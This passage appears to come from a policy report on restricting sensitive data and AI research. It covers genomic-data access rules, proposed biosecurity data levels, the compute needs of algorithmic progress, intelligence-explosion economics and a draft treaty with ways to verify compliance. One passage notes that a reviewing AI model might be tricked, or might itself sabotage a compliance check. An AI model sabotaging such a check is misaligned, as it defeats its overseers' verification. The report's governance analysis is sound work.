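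For years most approved users kept the data on their own institutions' computers, which left NIH dependent on the users' honesty and security. In 2019 a psychologist at Cleveland State University co-wrote a paper on ancestry and intelligence using dbGaP data. NIH later found that this use broke the terms of access, and it cut the psychologist off. The university dismissed the psychologist in 2022, more than two years after the paper came out.

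NIH tightened its rules three times in 2025. In January it began requiring users' computer systems to meet a federal security standard for sensitive information. It also told users not to share generative AI models trained on controlled-access genomic data, because a model might reproduce some of the data. In April it barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access archives.

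### The bulk data rule

NIH's rules cover only data that NIH controls. A Justice Department rule, also in force since April 2025, covers private companies and universities too. It limits transactions that would give the same six countries, or people and firms tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans.

The definition of "bulk" depends on the type of data. The rule applies to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the fingerprints or other biometric identifiers of more than 1,000, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000. Amounts add up over twelve months, so a company can't avoid the rule by sending 60 genomes in March and 60 in June. The rule still applies if the company removes names or encrypts the files.

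Selling or licensing such data to a covered buyer is illegal. An American company may still hire a covered supplier or employee to work with most types of data if it follows federal security requirements, but generally not to work with bulk genomic data or with blood or tissue samples from which such data could be derived. A company that sells bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to resell them to the six countries. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

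The rule has large exceptions for research. It exempts work done under a federal grant or contract, along with many clinical trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. It also exempts data that anyone can already get from an open archive. This last exception is sensible, since banning someone from sending a file that the recipient could download would achieve little, but it means the rule can protect only data that is still private.

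Like chip controls, the rule depends mostly on who receives something and hardly at all on what they want to study.

### Grading data by hazard

UK Biobank and NIH restrict data mainly to protect the people described in them. Some researchers want to restrict a small amount of biological data because AI models could learn from it how to make viruses more dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels.

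| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
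| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | How variants of potential human pandemic viruses come to exceed natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with one of the framework's designers, estimates that the restricted levels would cover about 1% of biological data.

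Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the controls only to newly created data. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would cover both private companies and scientists with government grants. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift restrictions on data about the virus responsible, because fast sharing saves lives.

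The case for starting with data is that computing and coding skill are becoming cheap, while measuring how a virus behaves still takes a laboratory, trained staff and a lot of money. This proposal would extend control from the laboratory, which is a physical step, to the measurements it produces.

The main objection is that perhaps nobody knows which 1% to restrict. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that it isn't feasible to identify in advance particular data points whose removal would prevent risky predictions without losing useful ones. A model that predicts whether a virus used in gene therapy is harmless needs some data on harmful ones. The main alternative is to leave out large amounts of data, which would mean losing much more research.

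Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially useful for dangerous predictions, yet some models already predict how well a virus will grow from its sequence alone. If ordinary sequences are enough, the top levels would restrict the wrong data. The proposal looks reasonable as a set of guesses to test, and the downsides of restricting a few new datasets in the meantime are fairly small.

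### Does leaving data out remove an ability?

Developers have already excluded certain viruses from the training data of ESM3, a model of proteins, and Evo 2, a model of genomes. Bloomfield and colleagues report that both models then did noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses.

The most useful numbers come from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models performed much worse on this subject and about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, an improvement of more than tenfold over earlier safeguards added after training. However, they could still use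 dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Evo 2 held up less well. Some of the researchers behind the data levels trained it further on 110 viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. It also improved at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, but only to a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

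Leaving data out of training therefore seems to remove abilities, at least in models of this size, and restoring them can take real effort. But it protects an open-weight model only as long as the missing data are hard to get, which is a good argument for combining exclusion with controlled access. This also makes acting late a problem, since anyone can already download the genomes of most known human viruses.

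### Copies, combinations and changed questions

Nobody can withdraw an open archive once others have copied it. The main public collections of DNA sequences in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange new entries daily, and researchers around the world keep local copies. The remaining obstacles to using these collections are mostly technical. Anthropic describes a test in which AI agents could not reliably retrieve records from a public virus database until a dedicated retrieval tool raised their accuracy to nearly 100%.

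Even restricted data are hard to recall. About 700 institutions whose contracts with UK Biobank have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. If each has a small chance p of leaking its copy in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n institutions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a thousand and n at 700, this is about 50% a year. The true value of p is unknown, but researchers have already leaked some copies by accident. Journals often require them to publish their code, and some have posted participants' records along with it on GitHub and similar sites. UK Biobank searches for these files, but it can't find a copy that someone has already saved privately.

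A trained AI model can be another kind of copy of a dataset. UK Biobank's oversight committee sees a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A check on outgoing files would have to treat the model's parameters as possibly containing records, even though they look nothing like a medical table.

Datasets that are harmless separately can also identify people when combined. UK Biobank's participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so sex and month of birth divide them into about 720 groups of roughly 700 people. One more fact, true of only one person in a thousand, will often leave a single candidate. UK Biobank tries to prevent this. For example, it gives a project participants' locations as either map squares or small census areas, but never both, because the area where they overlap could be much smaller than either.

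Until 2008, NIH let anyone download summary statistics from genetic studies, believing that totals for a whole group could reveal nothing about one member. That year, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could use these statistics to tell whether that person was in the group. NIH moved the statistics to controlled access, but people who had downloaded them still had them. Ten years later, it made most of them public again because it judged that the benefit to research outweighed a fairly small risk.

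Language models have made it easier to identify people from written data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of pseudonymous online profiles whose true matches were already known. At best, the models found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. Medical tables contain much less free text than online profiles, so the result gives no direct estimate for UK Biobank. In 14 years, UK Biobank has not learned of anyone identifying a participant without that person's help, but its oversight committee wants outside researchers to reassess the risk in light of the latest AI models.

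An approved user can also use the data to study an unapproved question. UK Biobank compares publications with the approved project, which catches only misuse that somebody publishes. Since 2016 or 2017 it has also accepted exploratory projects with no fixed hypothesis, so it isn't always clear which questions are unapproved. A person might try a few unapproved ideas in an afternoon, while a team of AI agents could try thousands. The new checks on outgoing files might not help, because a table of averages looks much the same whatever question it was made to answer.

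Logs are more promising. A secure environment can record every program that a researcher runs, and some environments publish the record. Like an AI developer, and unlike most chip owners, the data holder can then see what users are investigating, but someone still has to read the logs. The letter *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (*Nature*, 2026) warns that remote access cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for an international agreement on real-time auditing, legal accountability and proportionate sanctions.

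### What research loses

When UK Biobank closed its platform, it had to notify 28,582 researchers. The closure stopped analyses that were still running, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded project milestones. UK Biobank at first expected to reopen the platform in early May. In mid-November, almost seven months after the closure, Caixin still described a staged reopening.

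Waiting for approval holds up research even when nothing goes wrong, and NIH's committees can take months to decide on a request. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at lines of study that officials dislike, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Restricted data also make published results harder to check, because a sceptical reader has to apply for access before repeating the analysis.

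Secure environments are expensive, and training large AI models inside them would require far more computing than most now offer. Small laboratories might be unable to comply with the proposed data levels unless the government paid for a shared platform. Some kinds of work would be hard to do in secure environments even with enough funding. Researchers who analyse medical images objected to UK Biobank's platform because it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank exempted some projects so that they could keep downloaded data.

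A shared platform can also widen access. UK Biobank's genome data take up petabytes, more than most universities could store. The charity Wellcome has paid for computing credits to help researchers use the platform. A scientist with an approved project and an ordinary laptop can now analyse data that would once have required a supercomputing centre.

Tighter rules may be worth their drawbacks if they keep volunteers willing to take part. By May 22, only 158 people had confirmed that they were leaving UK Biobank because of the listings, or about one in 2,700 of those it could contact. A leak that identified people by name could lead many more to leave, and future studies would have to recruit from the same public.

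Rules based on nationality are harder to justify on these grounds. They shut out every researcher at an institution in a listed country, including those whose work could help patients everywhere. They may also exclude people who would report misuse. A researcher who was probably in China told UK Biobank about the April listings, and a second researcher, also presumed to be there, later wrote to it about another website.

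## AI research: experiments that run on computers

AI research depends on experiments, unlike mathematics. Researchers can't prove on paper that a new training method will produce a better language model, so they have to train a model with it and measure the result. These experiments are computations, and the only equipment they need is a set of chips. As AI models take over more of the thinking, more of the researchers' own work runs on chips too.

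Anyone who controlled compute could therefore affect every stage of the work. How much they could hold it back depends on how small a useful experiment can be and how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.

### From an idea to a full training run

A new algorithm usually goes through four stages. A researcher has an idea, such as a different way for a network to combine words, then trains one small model with the change and one without it and compares their errors. If the change helps, a team repeats the comparison on larger models. A developer then uses the change in a full training run, which can last three months or more and costs too much to repeat for every idea.

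In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to test 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. Barnett added up the computation in the experiments from the papers that introduced each innovation.

The idea stage takes far less compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of AI research tasks in which models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a day's work would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

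| Stage | Example | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A day's work by an AI researcher | About 10¹⁷ | 12 seconds |
| Small test | All the models in the paper that introduced the Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours |
| Larger test | The experiments behind the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a training budget | 10²³ | 5 months |
| Full training run | A leading model of 2025 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 40 to 400 years |

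The times assume that every chip runs at full speed, which real training does not reach.

By this estimate, the Chinchilla experiments used as much compute as a million days of AI research labour. The true number of days may be lower by a factor of ten or more, because agents also read a great deal and chips run less efficiently when generating text. Even so, having an idea takes much less compute than testing it on a large model.

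### How small can a useful test be?

About half of Barnett's 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s, or no more than about 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI used roughly that much computation to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s at full speed would finish 10²¹ operations in 35 hours, and renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $700. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used a single machine with eight older chips.

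Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation. Most of these calculate exactly the same result faster, so nobody had to train a whole model to check whether quality had suffered. Some did need many chips briefly; one method for spreading training across a cluster used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that a cluster of eight H100s is effectively undetectable, since no known method could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt that would restrict research as well as chips, and the finding that limits on compute are not enough suits that proposal. But Barnett's figures come from published papers, and anyone can check them.

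The figure of one half depends heavily on older work. All eight innovations from 2024 in the catalogue used more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Barnett found that computation grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If the trend continued, the median for this group would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, while the median hardware for all innovations would reach about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels, 10 to 100 times below what developers used for the leading models of 2025, could slow research.

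Researchers may also have used more computing power than they needed, since a team with thousands of chips has little reason to be frugal. However, Barnett's totals omit failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. If only one idea in 20 works and each test costs $700, a successful idea costs $14,000. The sizes of both effects are unknown, but failures would have to add a very large cost before a university department could no longer afford small tests.

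### Gains that grow with scale

A test on a small model helps only if its result still holds in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given quality of language model by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the improved parts of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together cut it by less than a factor of ten, and by less than the product of their separate gains.

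Most of the missing gain seems to come from two innovations that become more valuable as models grow. One is the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the standard networks for language before 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. When the team extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gap grew to a factor of about 350, even for Transformers trained with an outdated rule for dividing the budget.

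The other innovation was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers had published a rule in 2020, but in 2022 the DeepMind team that built the Chinchilla model showed that developers should use more data than it recommended. Both rules work about equally well on small models, so a small test would not have exposed the mistake. Later researchers blamed the mistake partly on the small models in OpenAI's experiments.

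Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. Their reconstruction reaches a total factor of 3,360, and the original estimate is 6.5 times as large. The reconstruction extrapolates from tiny models to training runs of more than 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total considerably. They did not test better selection of training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress.

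Barnett's results are compatible with these. The Transformer's inventors could see that it was better after 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though most of its advantage appeared later. But the Chinchilla rule could hardly have come from a small cluster. A cap at eight H100s would probably allow many modest improvements and an occasional large one, but researchers would not know which ideas would still work at scale. They might also discard an idea that makes small models worse and large ones better.

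However, researchers with less compute might look for different ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets kept growing. Under a cap, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small budgets.

### A hundred times more researchers

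Suppose AI models multiply the amount of research labour by 100 while the compute available for experiments stays the same. Economists often describe such a situation with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), measures how easily labour can replace compute. Set K, L and Y to 1 at the start and let a be 0.5. Then raise L to 100:

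| Elasticity | p | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Towards minus infinity | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. A million times the labour would raise it only to about 2, because the term for compute stays at 0.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which here is the square root of 100, or 10. As the elasticity approaches zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and there is only enough for one of the 100.

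The result also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a labour weight of one third and an elasticity of 1, output rises 4.6-fold instead of 10-fold.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. With w for the wage and c for the price of compute, the relationship is

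ln(K/L) = constant + elasticity × ln(w/c)

The data covered headcounts, pay, chip rental prices and training compute, with 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was 2.58. At that elasticity, with equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times the labour would produce about 35 times the output if compute stayed fixed.

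Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated the elasticity under a different assumption, that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments become more expensive as the largest model grows, even while each operation becomes cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

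The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute every year. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, which is a serious problem for estimating how much such experiments matter. The ratio may also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

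The two numbers are therefore most useful for showing how much depends on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some do. Many of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue do not, which makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe for AI research as a whole.

### How much of the research AI already does

Research labour inside AI companies is already growing in this way. According to figures that Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

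Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. AI is also improving at research. In one comparison of research decisions that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

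OpenAI says it has met its September 2026 goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Other results are less impressive. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that in November 2026 it tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

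It is harder to tell how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. Progress in AI has sped up, but this is weak evidence of automation's effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast as before. At that time developers were starting to build reasoning models, and AI still wrote very little of their code.

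### Returns to research effort

Good ideas get harder to find, so more research output does not necessarily produce faster progress. Economists summarise this with the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software immediately means more or better researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling in efficiency adds enough research effort to make the next doubling come sooner, and progress accelerates. Progress slows down over time if r is below 1.

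Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. To show what these would mean, they write A for the quality of software and set

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ describes how much extra labour speeds up discovery, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. People call this acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

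The calculation assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that neither compute nor data runs short. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with compute held fixed. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true value could be higher.

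Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They use Epoch AI's index of AI ability, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On their assumptions, the loop sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's reported fourfold gain, spread over 16 points of progress since early 2025, works out at

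4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9% a point. This is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, the threshold assumes that r is 1. At 1.9, the top of the range of central estimates, it would fall to about 8%. The gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that r combines. AI can learn to do more of the tasks in research, or it can do the same tasks with less compute. Progress of only the first kind spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks, while progress of only the second kind leaves research waiting on the tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the first kind and 1.07 for the second, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1. Both did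 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a shortage of compute could prevent an explosion even where both returns exceed 1.

### Would compute hold back rapid self-improvement?

Those who expect compute to be a bottleneck argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas at full scale. If compute is fixed, a million AI researchers would still have to share the same few large experiments. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the leading model in the same proportion. If developers use the freed compute to train a more capable model, a test at that model's scale takes as many chips as before. Full training runs also take months, however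 capable the people or programs that plan them.

The opposing argument is that better researchers would need fewer large experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas and stop bad tests early. They could also predict the results of large runs from small ones, as developers already do to some extent. Some improvements, like the faster calculations in Barnett's catalogue, need almost no experiments, and others can be added to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Davidson, whom Scher cites, and others have examined how serious the bottleneck would be, but Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established the answer.

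Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the overall pace of AI progress differ about eightfold. Anthropic estimates that staff would need to become about 40 times more productive, roughly ten times the gain it has observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. Different elasticities in the production function could roughly explain the gap. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 40 times the labour produces 1.95 times the output, close to Anthropic's estimate. With an elasticity of 1, five times the labour produces 2.2 times the output, close to Redwood's.

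Something between these positions seems most likely. AI researchers could progress quickly at first by finding the many improvements that small tests can confirm, then slow down as more of the remaining ideas need large tests. Even a temporary acceleration could be large enough to matter. At an elasticity of 0.8, with equal weights, 100 times the labour would produce more than five times the output.

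### When the researchers run on the same chips

A limit on compute would also reduce research output more if AI did the research. Suppose an authority halves a company's compute but the company keeps its human staff. With equal weights, research output falls by 27% if the elasticity is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, because the staff partly make up for the lost experiments. If AI does all the research on the same chips, halving the chips halves both experiments and labour, so output falls by 50% whatever the elasticity.

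A limit on compute would therefore hold back an automated laboratory more than one staffed by people, at least at first. But better software can make up for a shortage of chips. At the current pace, software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. If progress became ten times as fast, the halving would take about two weeks. The limit would last longer if experiments had to grow along with the leading models, which is another reason the disputed elasticity matters.

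The limit would also have to cover the right chips. Existing controls hardly affect small clusters, so they could miss much of the early testing. Large tests need hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, so an outsider is much more likely to notice them. But a company that legitimately owns a large data centre can run such tests alongside its other work.

### What data would decide it

A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but admit it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

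The survey would probably work better with larger changes. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Ten times the labour would multiply output by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively.

Companies could also check their existing records to see how many ideas that looked good in small models still helped in larger ones, and by how much. If small tests reliably showed which ideas work at larger scale, experiments would not have to grow with the frontier, and Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate would become more believable. Records of how research compute was divided between experiments and AI labour each year would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant one third. Tadepalli would prioritise measuring how fast models become more efficient, since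 knowing this rate would remove about 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations.

A few companies hold nearly all of this information, and they publish different measures and choose which ones to release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Comparable assessments of several companies, repeated as their models improve, would show whether research speeds up as AI labour increases or only when the companies add chips.

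## Proposals to restrict AI research and to check compliance

A limit on chips slows the largest AI experiments, but researchers can run many useful ones on clusters too small to find. The algorithms they discover reduce the number of chips that everyone else needs. Some people who want governments to halt AI development therefore want the halt to cover research as well as hardware.

### Why a limit on chips wears out

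The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for restricting it in this case.

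The main reason is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, and some ability takes F times more compute today than a limit allows, the limit stops working after

ln(F) / ln(g) years

Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is at the top of the range for leading models of 2025. The draft treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training above 10²² FLOP.

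| Fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year, as the draft assumes | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6.3-fold a year, or halving every 4.5 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold a year | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The last rate, from an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers learn to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Limits on chips would lower all these rates because researchers could run fewer experiments, so a real limit would last longer than the table suggests.

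Another reason is that the compute needed could fall suddenly. According to one estimate, the Transformer alone cut it 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Officials could anticipate a steady decline and lower their thresholds, but a jump like this might come without warning. The last reason is that researchers might find an alternative to today's neural networks that needs very little computing, and limits on chips would then have little effect.

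### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits on computing are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only listed methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
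| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold easily but would find the upper one impractical. Some open-weight models of 2025 exceeded the upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately for 30 days.

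The treaty would also restrict five kinds of research: much better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, approaches to AI other than machine learning, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and let the body review it. It would be illegal to conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The draft does not settle which of the five kinds belong in which class.

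Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal, and using existing models to prove theorems presumably would too. A broader version of Article VIII, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or more efficient. The November draft covers only training improvements that would significantly increase a model's abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed.

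Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment plants as a precedent. Force would be little use against a new algorithm that five people already know, so the treaty's success would depend on finding forbidden research early.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with research restrictions but does not specify exactly what a treaty would forbid. The mechanisms fall into four groups.

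| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, interviews with researchers, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations that could easily break the rules | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
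| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for model weights, secrecy for algorithms |

Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites cannot, such as the purpose of a project inside a military base. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The precedent for the rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret laboratory would not pay a fine, so the rewards would need other funding. Some states might object to other countries paying their citizens to inform on them.

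Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person on a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 99% for a project of 500 people but only 5% for a project of five. The chance would be lower if a government picked people for their loyalty.

Under automated code review, organisations such as OpenAI would have to declare themselves, and an AI system would screen all their code and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors might learn that a file contains a new training algorithm without learning how it works, which would protect trade secrets. The system can't check material it never receives, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that every review takes place. Someone might also trick the reviewing model, or the model might try to sabotage the check itself. Programmers already use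 similar tools to look for bugs and security flaws, but this is only a partial precedent because a company breaking a treaty would not want the tool to work.

Inspectors could catch the results of secret research by reviewing training runs. A team might discover a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster but need a large data centre to benefit fully from it. Under the treaty, inspectors would already be monitoring nearly all large data centres, so they could examine the training code for new methods. This check suits AI research because the most valuable improvements seem to be those whose benefits grow with scale. It can't detect a new method if both the research and the training happen in secret. Scher gives no precedent for it. The closest precedent in the draft treaty is probably START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared data from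 missile tests so that each could check how the other's missiles performed.

Limits on the spread of capable models are meant to keep models that can do AI research away from unmonitored chips, through better security at AI companies, rules on releasing weights, and company policies. They involve no monitoring themselves. Scher admits that company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state, and the limits come too late for weights that developers have already published. The nearest precedent is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The United States, by contrast, recently dropped its export control on model weights.

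### Secret data centres

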